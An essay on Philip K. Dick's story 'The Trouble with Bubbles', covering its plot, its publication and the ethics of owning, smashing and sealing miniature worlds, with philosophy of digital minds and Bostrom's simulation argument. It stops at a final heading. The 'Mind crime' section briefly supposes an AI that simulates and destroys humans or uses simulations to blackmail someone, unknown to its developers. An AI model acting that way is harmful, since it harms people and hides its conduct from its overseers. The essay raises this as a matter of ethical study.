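# Philip K. Dick's "The Trouble with Bubbles" and the Ethics of Creating Worlds

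## What happens in "The Trouble with Bubbles"?

"The Trouble with Bubbles" is a science fiction short story by the American writer Philip K. Dick (1928–1982), first published in the magazine *If* in September 1953. Its characters buy machines called Worldcraft bubbles that each hold and control a tiny world with living inhabitants. Owners spend years raising civilizations in their bubbles, enter them in competitions, and then smash them at parties. One man, Nathan Hull, thinks this is wrong and tries to outlaw it. He is asking what people owe to living beings whose whole world they control. Philosophers have since asked much the same question about beings inside computers, but the worlds in Dick's story are physical and sub-atomic in size.

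### Publication

Dick wrote the story near the start of his career. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction, in *Dick, Philip K*, dates his first published story in the genre to July 1952 and his best period to about 1958 to 1965, so this is one of the early magazine pieces that came before the well-known novels. The notes in Dick's *Complete Stories 3* record that his agents, the Scott Meredith Literary Agency, received the manuscript, then titled "Plaything", on January 13, 1953. The same notes list "Project: Earth" as reaching the agency a week earlier, although the fan site Philip K. Dick Fans calls "The Trouble with Bubbles" his first story of the new year.

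In "Project: Earth", an old man loses control of nine tiny people, his third version of a project after the first two also rebelled. In "Prominent Author", which the agency received that April, a commuter finds a race of tiny people through a leak in his travel machine and answers their written questions until they build a temple to him. Dick evidently had this situation on his mind that winter and spring.

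Joseph Eberle illustrated the story in the September 1953 issue, which the Internet Archive catalogues as Worlds of IF (1953). The biggest item in the issue was James Blish's novella "A Case of Conscience", in which a Jesuit scientist must judge an alien world. The wraparound cover illustrated Blish's novella, according to *If, September 1953* on the bibliographic site Author Wars. A British edition followed in February 1954, which *If, February 1954*, on the same site, describes as a truncated version of the American issue. The story then went out of print until 1987, five years after Dick's death, when it appeared in the second volume of his *Collected Stories*. Publishers have sold that volume, with some changes of contents, as *Second Variety*, *We Can Remember It for You Wholesale* and *Adjustment Team*.

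### The Contest Party

The story opens on a chilly morning. Hull, a member of the Directorate, the world's legislature, is on his way to Max Farley's house to pick up Julia Marlow. He sees a headline announcing that the Pacific Tube, a road link to Asia, is complete, and walks past a Worldcraft shop with the company's slogan, "Own Your Own World!"

Farley is giving a Contest Party, at which owners show their worlds to judges. These parties go on for days, and this one is in its third. The first room Hull looks into is empty except for couches, dirty glasses, used stimulant tubes and discarded clothes. Julia came against Hull's advice. She keeps a fixed smile for the other guests while she begs him in a whisper to get her out. When he asks when she last ate, she thinks it was two days ago. Farley assumes Hull owns a bubble. Hull does not, and is a little ironic about it.

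Before they can leave, the judges announce the winner. Lora Becker has been building worlds for sixty years and has entered every contest Bart Longstreet, another guest, can remember. She climbs onto the stand and turns on her bubble. The guests see a planet. She increases the magnification, and they see a pale green ocean and a city of towers under two suns. At maximum magnification, they see thousands of people in the city, in cars, on foot and crossing the bridges between buildings. She shouts at the room to look at them. Then she raises the bubble over her head and it crashes onto the stand, scattering glass, gears and tubes.

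The other owners take this as their signal. They stamp on their own bubbles and grind the controls underfoot, tearing at their clothes, and at least two people go down under the crowd. Dick describes the scene in openly sexual terms. He also rules out ignorance as an explanation for the destruction, because Becker has just shown everyone in the room the inhabitants at full magnification.

Longstreet, who works for the space-travel company Terran Spaceways, leaves with Hull and Julia, calling the others lunatics. On the way out he takes his own entry back from a robant (a robot servant) because he does not want to lose it. They look at it over breakfast at Hull's home in Canada. It holds a steaming jungle with large reptiles moving in the mud, roughly the late Jurassic. This is Longstreet's sixteenth try, and none of his worlds has reached mammals. Dick does not say what became of the other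 fifteen. The entry had no chance at the party, where half the worlds had reached the Eocene, at least ten had reached the Pliocene, and several had cities. Becker's civilization was nearly as advanced as the one that made the bubbles.

### How a bubble works, and why people want one

The reader learns about the machine partly at this breakfast and partly from a speech Hull gives later. Hull explains that there are infinitely many sub-atomic worlds, each a microscopic counterpart of the larger one. Almost a century before the story, the Worldcraft company found a way to control the forces in a small region of that sub-atomic realm precisely, "to thirty decimals", and used it to build a machine that an ordinary adult could operate.

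The owner follows an instruction manual, first setting the conditions for life to appear. Then, Longstreet says, the owner has to "feed it problems to make it evolve", which presumably means giving the organisms difficulties to adapt to. Evolution inside runs at a speed Hull calls incredible. A good owner can take a world from its first organisms to a civilization within a human lifetime, but Longstreet, a poor one, is stuck at reptiles. Controls on the outer surface adjust the view. The owner can also interfere directly by causing disasters the inhabitants can do nothing about. Hull lists tidal waves, earthquakes, tornadoes, fire, volcanoes and lightning.

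Worlds inside atoms were an old idea in science fiction by 1953. As The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction explains in *Great and Small*, writers took it from the Rutherford–Bohr model of the atom, in which electrons orbit a nucleus as planets orbit a sun. R. A. Kennedy's *The Triuneverse* used the idea in 1912, and Ray Cummings built a good part of his pulp career on it from 1919, beginning with *The Girl in the Golden Atom*. Miniature worlds where time runs faster had also appeared before, in stories such as Jack Williamson's "The Pygmy Planet" (1932) and Theodore Sturgeon's "Microcosmic God" (1941). Dick added the idea of selling such worlds as a mass-market product. His bubbles have manuals, competitions, and a preparation kit for children too young for the real thing.

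The bubbles contain physical worlds whose inhabitants are organisms with bodies. Readers now may take them for computer simulations, partly because Hull says a buyer comes into possession of "a virtual universe", but in 1953 that meant something that was a universe in effect. The story has thinking machines, including some that analyze bills for the legislature, but none of them runs a bubble. According to Hull, the sub-atomic worlds existed before anybody bought a machine to govern one, so an owner shapes and cultivates a world more than creates it from nothing.

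Dick never explains why breaking the machine would destroy the region it controls. If that region exists independently of the machine, its inhabitants might survive and be free of their owner. But Hull speaks of grinding planets and their inhabitants into dust, nobody in the story disputes it, and the plot needs it to be true.

Disappointment and idleness made people want bubbles. About a century earlier, explorers had reached the other eight planets of the solar system, counting Pluto, and found rock and sand, without even lichen. People had expected colonies, trade and meetings with other races, and above all the excitement of landing on a living world. Julia compares the disappointment to Columbus finding out that the world was flat. Forrest Packman, the inventor of the bubble, offered people worlds to have at home instead. People also had little to do with their days, because robots did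 the work.

Longstreet defends the hobby, at least as it began. He says it was creative, unlike television, which was passive, and he calls world-building the ultimate art form, a replacement for painting and music. Nearly everyone now has at least one bubble.

### Two explanations of the smashing

Hull says that the mood changed about ten years ago and has been getting worse. He blames frustration. People put the energy they would have spent exploring real planets into bubbles, but a bubble is too small to satisfy them, like a toy sailboat for a man who wants to go sailing. Eventually the owner takes out his pent-up frustration on the world he has built.

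Longstreet thinks this explanation is too elaborate. He says people simply have an inborn desire to kill and ruin things. Hull denies that any such instinct exists. He replies that human energy has no fixed direction, and that people are no more born wanting to destroy than wanting to carve ivory letter-openers. What they do depends on the outlets they have. Longstreet thinks it over and admits that Hull may be right.

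He gives way rather easily. Hull illustrates his theory with a child who pulls the wings off a fly out of curiosity and a taste for power, but that child hasn't been deprived of any planets. If children do this in ordinary circumstances, the example fits Longstreet's view at least as well as Hull's. Hull's theory also doesn't easily explain Becker's behavior. She has kept at her hobby for sixty years and is the most successful owner in the room, yet she breaks her best world just after it wins, when it has brought her everything a bubble can. One could argue that the prize only shows her how little a bubble has to give, but Dick writes the scene as ecstasy, with no sign of disappointment.

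If the urge to destroy is inborn, Longstreet should have it too. Yet after he loses the contest, in a room full of people breaking their bubbles, his first thought is to get his own safely home. Hull's theory can explain this, because Longstreet works for the company that is still trying to reach other stars and so has the outlet that the other guests lack.

Both men have trouble explaining when the change happened. People have been buying bubbles for most of a century, and if an instinct were responsible, they would have smashed worlds from the start. Hull can say that resentment builds up slowly, which helps, but the disappointment over the planets is as old as the bubbles, and he never explains why it led to smashing ten years ago. Neither man mentions the obvious conditions at the party, where the guests have had three days of drink and stimulants, very little sleep, and a crowd around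 them waiting for someone to begin. Julia comes closest when she says that the three days were building up to this.

The best evidence for Hull comes late in the story, when people hear of real inhabited planets and drop their bubbles almost at once. This shows that they wanted bubbles as a substitute for exploration, but the story ends before showing whether they would treat the real planets any better.

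### The bill

At the end of breakfast, Hull tells the others that he has introduced a bill to outlaw Worldcraft on moral grounds, and that he thinks it will pass.

The Directorate seats its members by class and color. Property owners wear white, industry and finance blue, the factory cooperatives and communal farms red, middle-class consumers green, and the professions gray. Hull is a gray. Machines usually analyze a bill and give the members an impartial report. Eldon von Stern, the floor leader, warns Hull that emotional speeches have gone out of style and that he will certainly lose if he makes one, but Hull thinks the matter is too important to leave to the machines.

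The bill would declare Worldcraft Industries a public menace and turn its property over to the State. Hull explains how the bubbles work and points out that no law stops an owner from raising a civilization and then crushing it. He then makes the claim his argument depends on: "These minute civilizations are not dreams. They are real." He starts to say what the inhabitants are but doesn't finish the sentence. Members are coughing and murmuring, and some have switched off their speakers. He hurries on, comparing the owners to gods and their worlds to toys and playthings (an echo of the manuscript's title), and says that humanity owes these civilizations protection. Some members get up and stroll out. The only applause is a faint ripple from the gray seats.

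Nobody speaks against Hull, but he loses the vote 400 to 35, and some of his own group vote against him. Because Dick gives the other side no argument, the result looks more like boredom than disagreement.

While von Stern is still counting the vote, Packman comes over to talk to Hull. Packman is a hundred and seven years old, half blind, kept alive by hormones and transfusions, and leaning on a robant. He sits with the white-shirted property owners because he regards worlds as real estate and because property has more prestige than industry. He liked Hull's speech, which reminded him of what people used to say about William Jennings Bryan, the American orator of the turn of the twentieth century. But he thinks Hull doesn't know enough about people. At Hull's age, Packman too believed that people would respond once they saw the moral issues. "But people aren't like that," he says. He adds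 that somebody could develop Hull's potential, which sounds like the start of a job offer. Hull scarcely listens because he is trying to hear the vote past the robant's metal body.

Packman has an obvious interest in believing what he says, but the vote supports his view, and so does Becker's party, where the guests could see exactly whom they were about to destroy. Julia draws a more practical lesson from the defeat, saying that the company is too big to fight and that bubbles will be part of life unless somebody can offer people an alternative.

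### The end of the craze

Longstreet, who had slipped away during the vote, comes back and hands von Stern a message. Von Stern interrupts the next item of business to read it aloud. Spaceways ships near Proxima Centauri have met trading scouts from a civilization outside the galaxy and exchanged messages with them. The company's ships are now heading for the Arcturus system. The members leap up, screaming with joy. Packman stands still with his eyes shut while his robant puts out braces to hold him up.

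More news comes out on the drive home. Arcturus is supposed to have seven or eight fertile planets, some with inhabitants and some with only forest and ocean. According to the traders, most systems have at least one usable planet. The traders visited the solar system long ago and may have traded with early humans. Longstreet had known for some time that something was coming but kept quiet in case the first reports were wrong. He was waiting for the market to end Worldcraft, which explains why he could tell Hull at the Directorate, "You can't moralize Worldcraft away," and why Hull's bill never worried him much.

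It does so within a page. Crowds pour out of the buildings and underground factories, cheering and throwing paper from the windows, and Hull remarks with satisfaction that they are working it off as they should. Investors are already dumping Worldcraft stock, which is now worthless. The members who sat through Hull's speech in silence are delighted about something else, and the bubbles have become dull, but nobody has changed their mind about the beings inside them.

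Hull still expects things to turn out well for the inhabitants. He thinks the State will probably take over the remaining bubbles and seal them off so that the people inside can decide their own future, which is close to what his bill would have done with the company's property. But this is only a guess, since nobody in the story gives such an order, and a population that has lost interest in its bubbles has no particular reason to take care of them.

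### The Pacific Tube

Hull is driving Julia home. She lives in Hong Kong, which used to be a long way off, but the Tube is open now and they can go by car. They talk about his staying for a few days, and she suggests they take out cohabitation papers. Then Hull notices they should have reached the Tube already.

An obstruction signal is flashing ahead, and cars are pulling over on all sides. A soldier tells them to turn around because the rescue crews need the whole road. An earthquake about halfway out has broken the Tube in ten places. A Red Cross ship lands, and dollies carry injured men to it. Two exhausted relief workers climb into the back of Hull's car and ask him to drive them to town for more help.

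Julia asks how the Tube could have been destroyed and whether its builders had allowed for earthquakes. One of the workers says the earthquake was a big one and nobody expected it. The Tube is a total loss, with thousands of cars and tens of thousands of people in it. The other worker grunts and calls it "an act of God."

Hull stiffens. Julia asks him what is wrong, and he says it is nothing. She asks again, but he does not answer, and the story ends on his face, which shows a "startled, growing horror".

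## What would the owners owe the beings in their bubbles?

Hull loses his thread partway through his speech to the Directorate, so a reader has to put his argument together for him. It comes to something like this:

1. The inhabitants of the bubbles are real.
2. In the most advanced bubbles, they are on a cultural par with their owners.
3. Beings like that have moral status, meaning that their interests count for their own sake.
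4. Smashing a bubble kills everyone in it.
5. So the law should forbid it.

Hull says the first two outright and comes close to the fourth. He never states the third because he breaks off at "The microscopic inhabitants are". If the missing word was "alive", the claim would be too weak, since moss is alive. "People" would cover Lora Becker's city but not Longstreet's reptiles. "Conscious" would probably cover both, but Hull would have to explain how he knew they were conscious.

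To get from the first four steps to the fifth, Hull also has to assume that it is wrong to kill beings with moral status for fun, which few would deny, and that the law should deal with this wrong. His bill goes further. It would outlaw every bubble, including one whose owner has looked after it for decades and does not intend to break it. To justify that, he needs either an argument against making or keeping worlds at all, or evidence that owners usually end up smashing their bubbles.

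### Is anyone in there?

Dick's story supports the first step in Hull's argument, that the inhabitants are conscious. They have bodies, descend from simpler organisms, and live under forces that Hull calls "directly analogous" to those of the larger universe. Anyone who thinks that other people and animals are conscious has much the same reasons to think that the inhabitants are.

This is the disputed step for a simulated being, one whose mind (if it has one) comes from a computer program. A running program certainly exists, but people disagree about whether it could have experiences, and so whether there would be anybody for an owner to wrong.

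The philosopher David Chalmers, in *Reality+* (2022), argues that a perfect simulation of a human brain would have the same sort of consciousness as the original. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, tentatively agree that the right computational structure can produce experience in silicon as well as in a brain. *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* (Schwitzgebel and Garza, 2015) offers one argument for this view. If a small part of someone's brain is replaced with an artificial part that contributes identically to her psychology, she keeps all her rights. If this is repeated until nothing biological is left, the result is an artificial being with the rights of a human. The argument assumes that consciousness survives each replacement, which opponents of the view deny.

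John Searle gave the best-known reason for denying it. He imagined a man in a room who knows no Chinese and uses a huge table to look up which Chinese characters to pass out in reply to the ones that come in. He might seem fluent to people outside, yet he understands none of the Chinese, and Searle concluded that manipulating symbols is not enough for understanding. As Schwitzgebel and Garza point out, Searle still allowed that some machine might understand Chinese, though not just by running a program.

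In a passage quoted in *Only what is alive can be conscious*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth ties experience to the way living bodies regulate and regenerate themselves, and says that this process is not computational. If Seth is right, the people in Becker's city can be as conscious as she is, while an exact computer simulation of the city may contain no conscious beings. Someone who holds this view could vote for Hull's bill and still think it acceptable to delete the simulation.

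Nobody can settle this at present, so an owner of a simulated city would have to act in doubt, and that doubt is a reason to spare the city. In a newer paper, *Sentience and Moral Status*, Chalmers considers nonconscious humanoids who probably don't matter morally. He reckons that even one chance in a thousand that they matter as much as chickens would make it reasonable to save a thousand of them over one chicken. Suppose the simulated city holds a million inhabitants, and its owner sees one chance in a thousand that they matter as much as humans do. Deleting the city is then as bad, in expectation, as killing a thousand humans, while sparing it means giving up an evening's entertainment. Such calculations can mislead, because a large enough number makes any far-fetched possibility look urgent, but they are fairly safe when the owner gives up so little by sparing the beings.

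### Who counts, and on what grounds

In his second step, Hull describes the beings as on a cultural par with his own civilization, as if building towers and bridges had earned them protection. This is an odd measure, because city-builders have no better claim to their lives than hunter-gatherers do. Culture matters to his argument mainly as evidence that the beings have minds.

Chalmers thinks consciousness is what gives a being moral status, and supports this with a thought experiment. A runaway trolley will hit either one conscious human or five "zombies", beings very like humans but with no conscious experience. Most people Chalmers has polled would let the zombies die. When the choice is between one conscious chicken and a whole planet of zombies, opinions are divided, and Chalmers wavers too. The later paper is more cautious and allows that intelligence or agency might give a being some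 moral status without consciousness.

Peter Singer, whose book *Animal Liberation* (1975) inspired the modern animal-rights movement, holds that a being matters morally only if it can suffer or enjoy things. Chalmers thinks this is almost obviously false. He imagines a being that perceives, thinks and pursues goals such as advancing science, but never feels pleasure or pain. Chalmers says it would be monstrous to kill such a being to save an hour's drive. Some philosophers reply that a creature without feelings would have no real desires, and so no interests to harm. This dispute matters for designed minds, which somebody might build to think without feeling, but much less for the bubbles, since animals that evolved by coping with danger almost certainly feel pain and fear.

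Schwitzgebel and Garza try to avoid choosing a theory. Their no-relevant-difference argument has two premises. The first is that if one being deserves a certain degree of moral consideration and another does not, some relevant difference between them must explain why. The second is that some possible artificial intelligences do not differ from humans in any such respect. It follows that some possible AIs deserve consideration similar to that of humans. The conclusion is deliberately weak, since it does not identify any existing or planned machine as one of them. Hull can claim more, because there are actual candidates in almost every home.

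An owner who denies owing the beings in her bubble anything has to name a relevant difference between them and humans. Schwitzgebel and Garza's view rules out size, because they think the kind of body a being has matters only insofar as it affects the being's psychology and social relationships. They also reject legal ownership as a justification, comparing it to human slavery. A follower of Thomas Hobbes might have a better argument, that duties come from agreements and the owner owes the inhabitants nothing because they can't bargain with her or threaten her. Schwitzgebel and Garza answer that killing an intelligent alien without a very strong reason would be grossly wrong, whether or not anybody had made an agreement with it. This answer appeals to intuition, and a determined Hobbesian could reject it, but only by granting that visiting aliens would do no wrong in killing humans for their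 own benefit.

### "You owe your life to me"

The owner could also argue that because the inhabitants would not exist without her, she may end their lives when she likes, as long as those lives have been worth having. Schwitzgebel and Garza call this the objection from existential debt. They imagine a robot with a human-like mind that costs $1,000 to build and $10 a month to run. After two years, its maker would rather spend the $10 on a magazine subscription than keep it running. When the robot protests, the maker calls it ungrateful.

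Some people defend eating humanely raised meat in a similar way. The steer has a good life, and it would have had no life if the rancher had not meant to slaughter it. Schwitzgebel and Garza are unsure whether this argument works for the steer, but they reject it for the robot. They compare the maker to a couple, Ana and Vijay, who have a son, give him eight happy years, and kill him painlessly on his ninth birthday because they want to buy a boat. Ana and Vijay say they would never have had him if they had known they would have to support him until he was eighteen. Nobody would accept this from parents, and Schwitzgebel and Garza see no reason to accept it from the maker of a comparable mind.

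They argue that the objection supports the opposite conclusion, because someone who deliberately brings a mind into existence is responsible for its welfare and so owes it more than she owes a stranger. The closest model is often a parent, but they think a god is a better one when the maker has deep control over the being and its surroundings. Someone who buys and launches a mind that somebody else built has similar responsibilities. This fits the bubble owners well, since they started life in machines that Worldcraft built.

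The debt is weaker in the bubbles than in the robot's case. The sub-atomic worlds already existed, and each person in Becker's city was born to parents, after countless generations that Becker did not individually make. But she does have full control, and that is the part of the relationship that adds to her duties.

### Mind crime

In *Superintelligence* (2014), a book on the dangers of very capable AI, Nick Bostrom uses the term "mind crime" for a related kind of wrong, one done to conscious beings inside a computer. Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 12* (2014), a reading-group guide to the book, gives the example of an AI that simulates humans to learn about human psychology and then quickly destroys them. An AI might also simulate people to blackmail someone outside. Later writers have widened the term. Nathan Rourke's 2025 book *Mind Crime*, which Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics* discusses,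 applies it to the abuse and exploitation of digital minds generally.

In both cases, an outsider with complete power over the victims' world ends it, and they can't appeal to anyone. The guests at Farley's party destroy physical worlds for pleasure and in front of witnesses, whereas the AI in Bostrom's example destroys computed minds as a by-product of a calculation. The AI need not feel any malice, and its developers might not know about the deaths. It could also repeat the calculation as often as it found useful, with new people each time, so the deaths could far outnumber those at the Contest Parties.

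Becker is easier to blame than the AI, but the AI would be harder to stop. Anyone who walks into the lounge can see what the owners are doing, but people have no agreed way of telling which computations are persons. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Nonperson Predicates* proposes working on the easier half of that problem, which is recognizing some processes as definitely not conscious so that an AI could keep to those. Developers could do this without a full theory of consciousness. It would help those who want to avoid doing harm, but it wouldn't have protected Becker's city, because she knew what was in her bubble.

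Bostrom and Shulman argue that society will need to monitor privately owned computers that could hold minds, with something like the services that protect children from abuse at home. An inspector could be a digital mind that reports any crime it finds and then erases its memory of everything else. They also say that nobody should create suffering digital minds for entertainment. They think systems that imitate suffering without feeling it might be acceptable substitutes, though some people would still object on grounds of dignity. A computer company could therefore sell Becker an empty city to smash, but Packman's machine can't produce one because all its cities have living people in them.

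### Making a world

An owner can do several different things to a bubble world, and one can be wrong even if another isn't, but Hull treats owning a bubble as a single wrong.

Early in a bubble's history it contains only rock and water, so there is no one its owner could wrong. Chalmers makes a similar point about simulations. Cosmologists simulate galaxies without asking an ethics board, and simulating the evolution of plants would hardly be different. The ethical difficulty starts when minds appear. Bostrom took it up in the 2003 paper that set out the simulation argument (roughly, that we are probably simulated unless civilizations rarely gain or rarely use the power to simulate people like us). In a passage quoted in Utopia or Dystopia's *The Ethics of a Simulated Universe* (2013), Bostrom says it is not clear that creating a human race is immoral, since people tend to see great value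 in the existence of their own. Utopia or Dystopia replies that the inhabitants' suffering may be a more serious matter than Bostrom appears to believe.

The way the bubbles work gives that reply some support. Owners feed a world problems to make it evolve, and natural selection mostly solves such problems by killing the animals that fail to cope. To get a city, Becker had to run a world through all the hunger and predation that come before one. Bostrom and Shulman hold that running a computation in half the time gives the same amount of experience. If the same is true of living brains, speeding up a world's history does not reduce the suffering in it.

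This makes Longstreet, the most sympathetic of the owners, harder to excuse. Hull's second step doesn't cover worlds like his, which never get past reptiles, but few people think animals count for nothing. *The Interests of Digital Minds*, on Bostrom's website, asks the reader to imagine kicking a dog whose owner dislikes dogs and has given permission. The kick still wrongs the dog, though not the owner. The paper also notes that the United Kingdom requires a licence for any project that experiments on living vertebrates or cephalopods. Reptiles are vertebrates, so by that standard Longstreet would have needed permission for each of his sixteen tries. Hull never considers licensing, which might have been easier to pass than a ban.

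The existential debt objection is also most plausible here, since Longstreet's animals are closer to the steer than to Ana and Vijay's son. But the rancher can at least say that the steer had a good life and that its death fed somebody. Longstreet would have neither excuse if he threw away his earlier worlds because they had stopped improving.

Longstreet owes the reptiles in his worlds whatever he owes them as reptiles. One might argue that he owes them more because their world could someday hold people, and ending it would destroy those people in advance. Some philosophers think that what a being could become raises its moral status, but Bostrom and Shulman note that the relevant kind of potential has to do with what would happen by default, or nearly so. A boulder would not deserve special treatment just because some technology could turn it into a superintelligence. After fifteen failures,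 the default for a world in Longstreet's hands is more reptiles.

### Intervening in it

An owner clearly shouldn't send disasters for amusement, but it is less clear what she should do about earthquakes that would happen anyway. Schwitzgebel and Garza argue that someone who runs a simulated world of conscious beings, with power to cause disasters and raise the dead, would have the obligations of a god. These probably include a duty to see that the inhabitants don't suffer needlessly. If so, an owner who can prevent an earthquake needs a reason for letting it happen. Hull wants the inhabitants left to themselves, which conflicts with protecting them. Good parents do some of both, preventing some falls and allowing others.

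The obvious way to find out what the inhabitants want is to ask them. In Sentience Institute's *Simulations and Catastrophic Risks*, one possible advantage of simulated experiments is that the participants might be able to consent. Nobody in Dick's story tries to talk to the people in a bubble, although those people build cities and could presumably read a message.

The difference in time might make it hard for an owner to communicate with the beings in her bubble. Life on Earth took something like three and a half billion years to produce cities. If Becker's world took as long by its own clock, and she managed it in sixty years, then on average almost two years passed inside for every second outside. An owner who asked a question would get her answer from a later generation. But the guests at the party can watch people walking about, so either an owner can slow a world down or its evolution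 takes some shortcut. Dick doesn't say which. If an owner does control the clock, she can also decide how many generations live and die in an hour of her own time.

### Switching it off

A bubble has an off switch, and nobody in the story regards using it as killing. Longstreet switches his off at Hull's breakfast table when Julia has seen enough, though presumably this only turns off the view.

Switching off a computer simulation could mean several things. An operator might save its exact state, stop it and restart it a year later without the inhabitants noticing. Bostrom and Shulman compare restarting an emulated human brain to waking from a coma. Deleting the only copy would be a death, and deleting one copy of many is somewhere between a pause and a death. Schwitzgebel and Garza suggest that if a being splits into five nearly identical ones and one of them dies ten minutes later, this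 is less of a tragedy than the death of a being with no duplicates. Hull's fourth step is therefore uncertain for simulated beings, because ending the program may not end them, but the beings in Dick's story have no backups.

Becker's citizens probably die too quickly to suffer, but killing them still takes the rest of their lives. Ana and Vijay wrong their son in the same way, though he doesn't suffer either. Becker isn't killing to save anyone, and Chalmers thinks it would be wrong to kill five simulated people even to save one ordinary human.

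### Sealing it off

Hull hopes for sealed bubbles whose inhabitants determine their own futures. Owners have been smashing bubbles for ten years, so there is a good case for sealing them, which would at least protect the inhabitants from their owners' whims.

A sealed bubble still has the climate, dangers and history its owner gave it. If she made volcanoes erupt often to speed up evolution, sealing the bubble might leave the inhabitants with the eruptions and remove the one person who could reduce them. Schwitzgebel and Garza say that a maker should either support the mind she has made or send it out "with a fair shot of leading a satisfactory existence". Whether sealing meets that standard depends on the world. Becker's city might have managed well enough had it survived, but Longstreet's reptiles can't determine their own future in any sense that Hull would recognize.

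A world in a bubble also cannot become independent as a grown child does, because it depends on the machine around it, which will presumably wear out. Someone will have to maintain the machine, probably for longer than any owner has lived, and will need a way into it to make repairs. The caretaker who replaced the owner would have most of the same powers over the inhabitants.

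## What does the ending imply, and does it give owners a reason for mercy?

Hull is horrified in the last scene because a relief worker has just called the earthquake an act of God, and Hull had recently told the Directorate that owners are like gods to the people in their bubbles. He seems to be wondering whether somebody owns his world. The World Dick Made's *The Trouble With Bubbles* also reads the scene this way, and adds that only Hull sees the implication. Dick never says whether Hull's world has an owner.

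### Is Hull's world a bubble?

Dick prepares the reader for the idea that Hull's own world is a bubble. Hull lists earthquakes among the disasters an owner can inflict. Becker's prize world had cars, bridges and a civilization nearly as advanced as Hull's, so people in a modern city could still be living in a bubble. The disaster also fits Longstreet's claim that an owner has to feed a world problems, since an owner might think a civilization that has just joined two continents by road is ready for a hard one.

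The earthquake, though, gives Hull little evidence that his world has an owner. The edges of the Pacific have more earthquakes than anywhere else on Earth, so a road across the ocean would probably be hit by a big one eventually, with or without an owner. "Act of God" is a stock phrase for any natural disaster, and the tired man who uses it doesn't seem to mean it literally.

A reader has more evidence, because Dick chose both the disaster and the phrase and put them at the very end. He almost certainly wanted readers to suspect that Hull's world is a bubble. But he may have meant only that Hull, after arguing for the rights of tiny people, comes to fear that he is one, and every line of the scene fits both readings.

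Philip K. Dick Fans connects the trouble in "the real world" with the discovery of new planets. It is hard to believe that an owner caused the earthquake in response to that news, or to the opening of the Tube, because bubbles run so fast. If Hull's world ran as fast as Becker's probably did on average, a day in it would last less than two thousandths of a second for its owner. She could have aimed the earthquake at the Tube only if she had slowed his world down first.

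Hull's world also seems large for a bubble. Becker's bubble held at least a planet and two suns, but people in Hull's world have just heard from traders from outside the galaxy. This doesn't settle whether Hull's world is a bubble, since a Worldcraft machine controls only a small region of the sub-atomic realm and Dick doesn't say what lies beyond it. Perhaps visitors could enter from there.

Telltale Books' *The Trouble with Bubbles* finds two ideas in the story: that universes are atoms in greater universes, and that beings from other universes are manipulating us. Hull's speech supports the first idea much better than the second. Since the sub-atomic worlds existed before the machines, his own world could lie inside a larger one and still have no owner.

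### The simulation argument

Hull had a better reason to worry than the earthquake, and he had it at breakfast. The reasoning comes from Bostrom (2003), in *Are you living in a computer simulation?*, which is about computed worlds. Bostrom calls a civilization "posthuman" once it has most of the technology that physical laws allow. Such a civilization could run "ancestor simulations", which reproduce the whole mental history of people like its own forebears. Bostrom argues that at least one of these three statements is true:

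1. Almost no civilizations at our level survive to become posthuman.
2. Almost no posthuman civilizations are interested in running ancestor simulations.
3. Almost all people with experiences like ours live in simulations.

The argument is mostly arithmetic. Let *s* be the fraction of civilizations that survive to become posthuman, *w* the fraction of those that want to run ancestor simulations, and *n* the average number that each of these runs. For every unsimulated history, there are then *s* × *w* × *n* simulated ones. If simulated and unsimulated histories contain the same number of people on average, the fraction of people who live in simulations is

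(*s* × *w* × *n*) / (*s* × *w* × *n* + 1)

Bostrom expects *n* to be enormous. By the paper's rough estimates, a computer with the mass of a large planet could run an ancestor simulation in one second using less than a millionth of its power. Suppose one civilization in ten survives, one in a hundred of the survivors is interested, and each of those runs a million simulations. The product is 1,000, so 1,000 out of every 1,001 people would live in simulations. The fraction of people who are simulated can be well below one only if *s* or *w* is tiny.

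Bostrom uses a "bland indifference principle" to get from that fraction to what a person should believe. If a fraction *x* of all people with human-type experiences live in simulations, and nothing about your experiences suggests which group you are in, you should be *x* confident that you live in one. Bostrom compares this to a stretch of DNA with no noticeable effects that some percentage of people carry. Until you take a test, that percentage is the right estimate of your chance of carrying it. Bostrom also points out that if almost everyone is in a simulation and everyone bets on being in one, almost everyone wins.

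The same reasoning works for bubbles. Suppose there are 1,000 created worlds and one uncreated world, meaning an inhabited world that nobody outside it made or controls. Each has the same number of people, and none of them can tell which sort of world they are in. Someone who knows only this should put her chance of living in the uncreated world at 1 in 1,001. But the count should include only people who could ask the question. If only ten of the created worlds ever get past animals, her chance rises to 1 in 11. This would matter a good deal for bubbles, since only some of the worlds at Farley's party had cities.

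Bostrom suggests dividing one's confidence roughly evenly among the three statements rather than concluding that we are simulated. Hull has less room for doubt, because his civilization has survived long enough to make worlds and nearly everyone in it wants one. Bostrom says that running ancestor simulations would give us strong evidence against the first two statements, and we would then have to conclude that we live in a simulation. Hull's contemporaries have done something similar with physical worlds for almost a century, so he could have begun to worry as soon as he saw a bubble with a city in it.

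Someone who is sure that no computation is conscious, and who knows that she is conscious, can escape Bostrom's conclusion, because she can conclude that she is not simulated. Hull can't use this reasoning to rule out living in a bubble, because the people in bubbles have brains and bodies like his.

### When the worlds are infinite in number

The example with 1,001 worlds works because the numbers are finite. Hull tells the Directorate that there are infinitely many sub-atomic worlds. If he means this literally, the odds may be undefined.

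Suppose there are infinitely many created worlds and infinitely many uncreated ones. We could list them by repeating one uncreated world followed by 1,000 created ones forever, so that 1 world in 1,001 is uncreated. We could also list the same worlds with 1,000 uncreated ones before each created one, so that 1,000 in every 1,001 are uncreated. Both lists include every world, because neither kind ever runs out, and nothing in the worlds themselves makes one list the right one. The same problem arises outside Dick's story, and *The Simulation Argument FAQ* (Bostrom, 2025) has a separate question on the infinite case.

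An answer requires a rule for counting. In ordinary space, one could count the worlds inside a growing sphere and see whether the fraction approaches a fixed value. For bubbles, it might be natural to take one civilization at a time and count the sub-atomic worlds beneath it. Packman's company can have sold only a finite number of machines, which is a vanishing share of infinitely many worlds, so by this count nearly all sub-atomic worlds have no owner.

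Most of those worlds may be empty, since an owner has to set the conditions for life to appear. But if life starts without help in even one world out of a trillion, infinitely many of them still contain life, while the number of bubbles is finite. Under this rule, Hull may well live inside an atom but probably doesn't live in a bubble, though a different rule could give a different answer.

Dick may have used "infinite" to mean "very many". If so, the odds are well defined, but Hull doesn't know the numbers he would need to calculate them. He can still be afraid without knowing the odds, and an owner might not need to know them to start behaving better.

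### Behaving well in case somebody is watching

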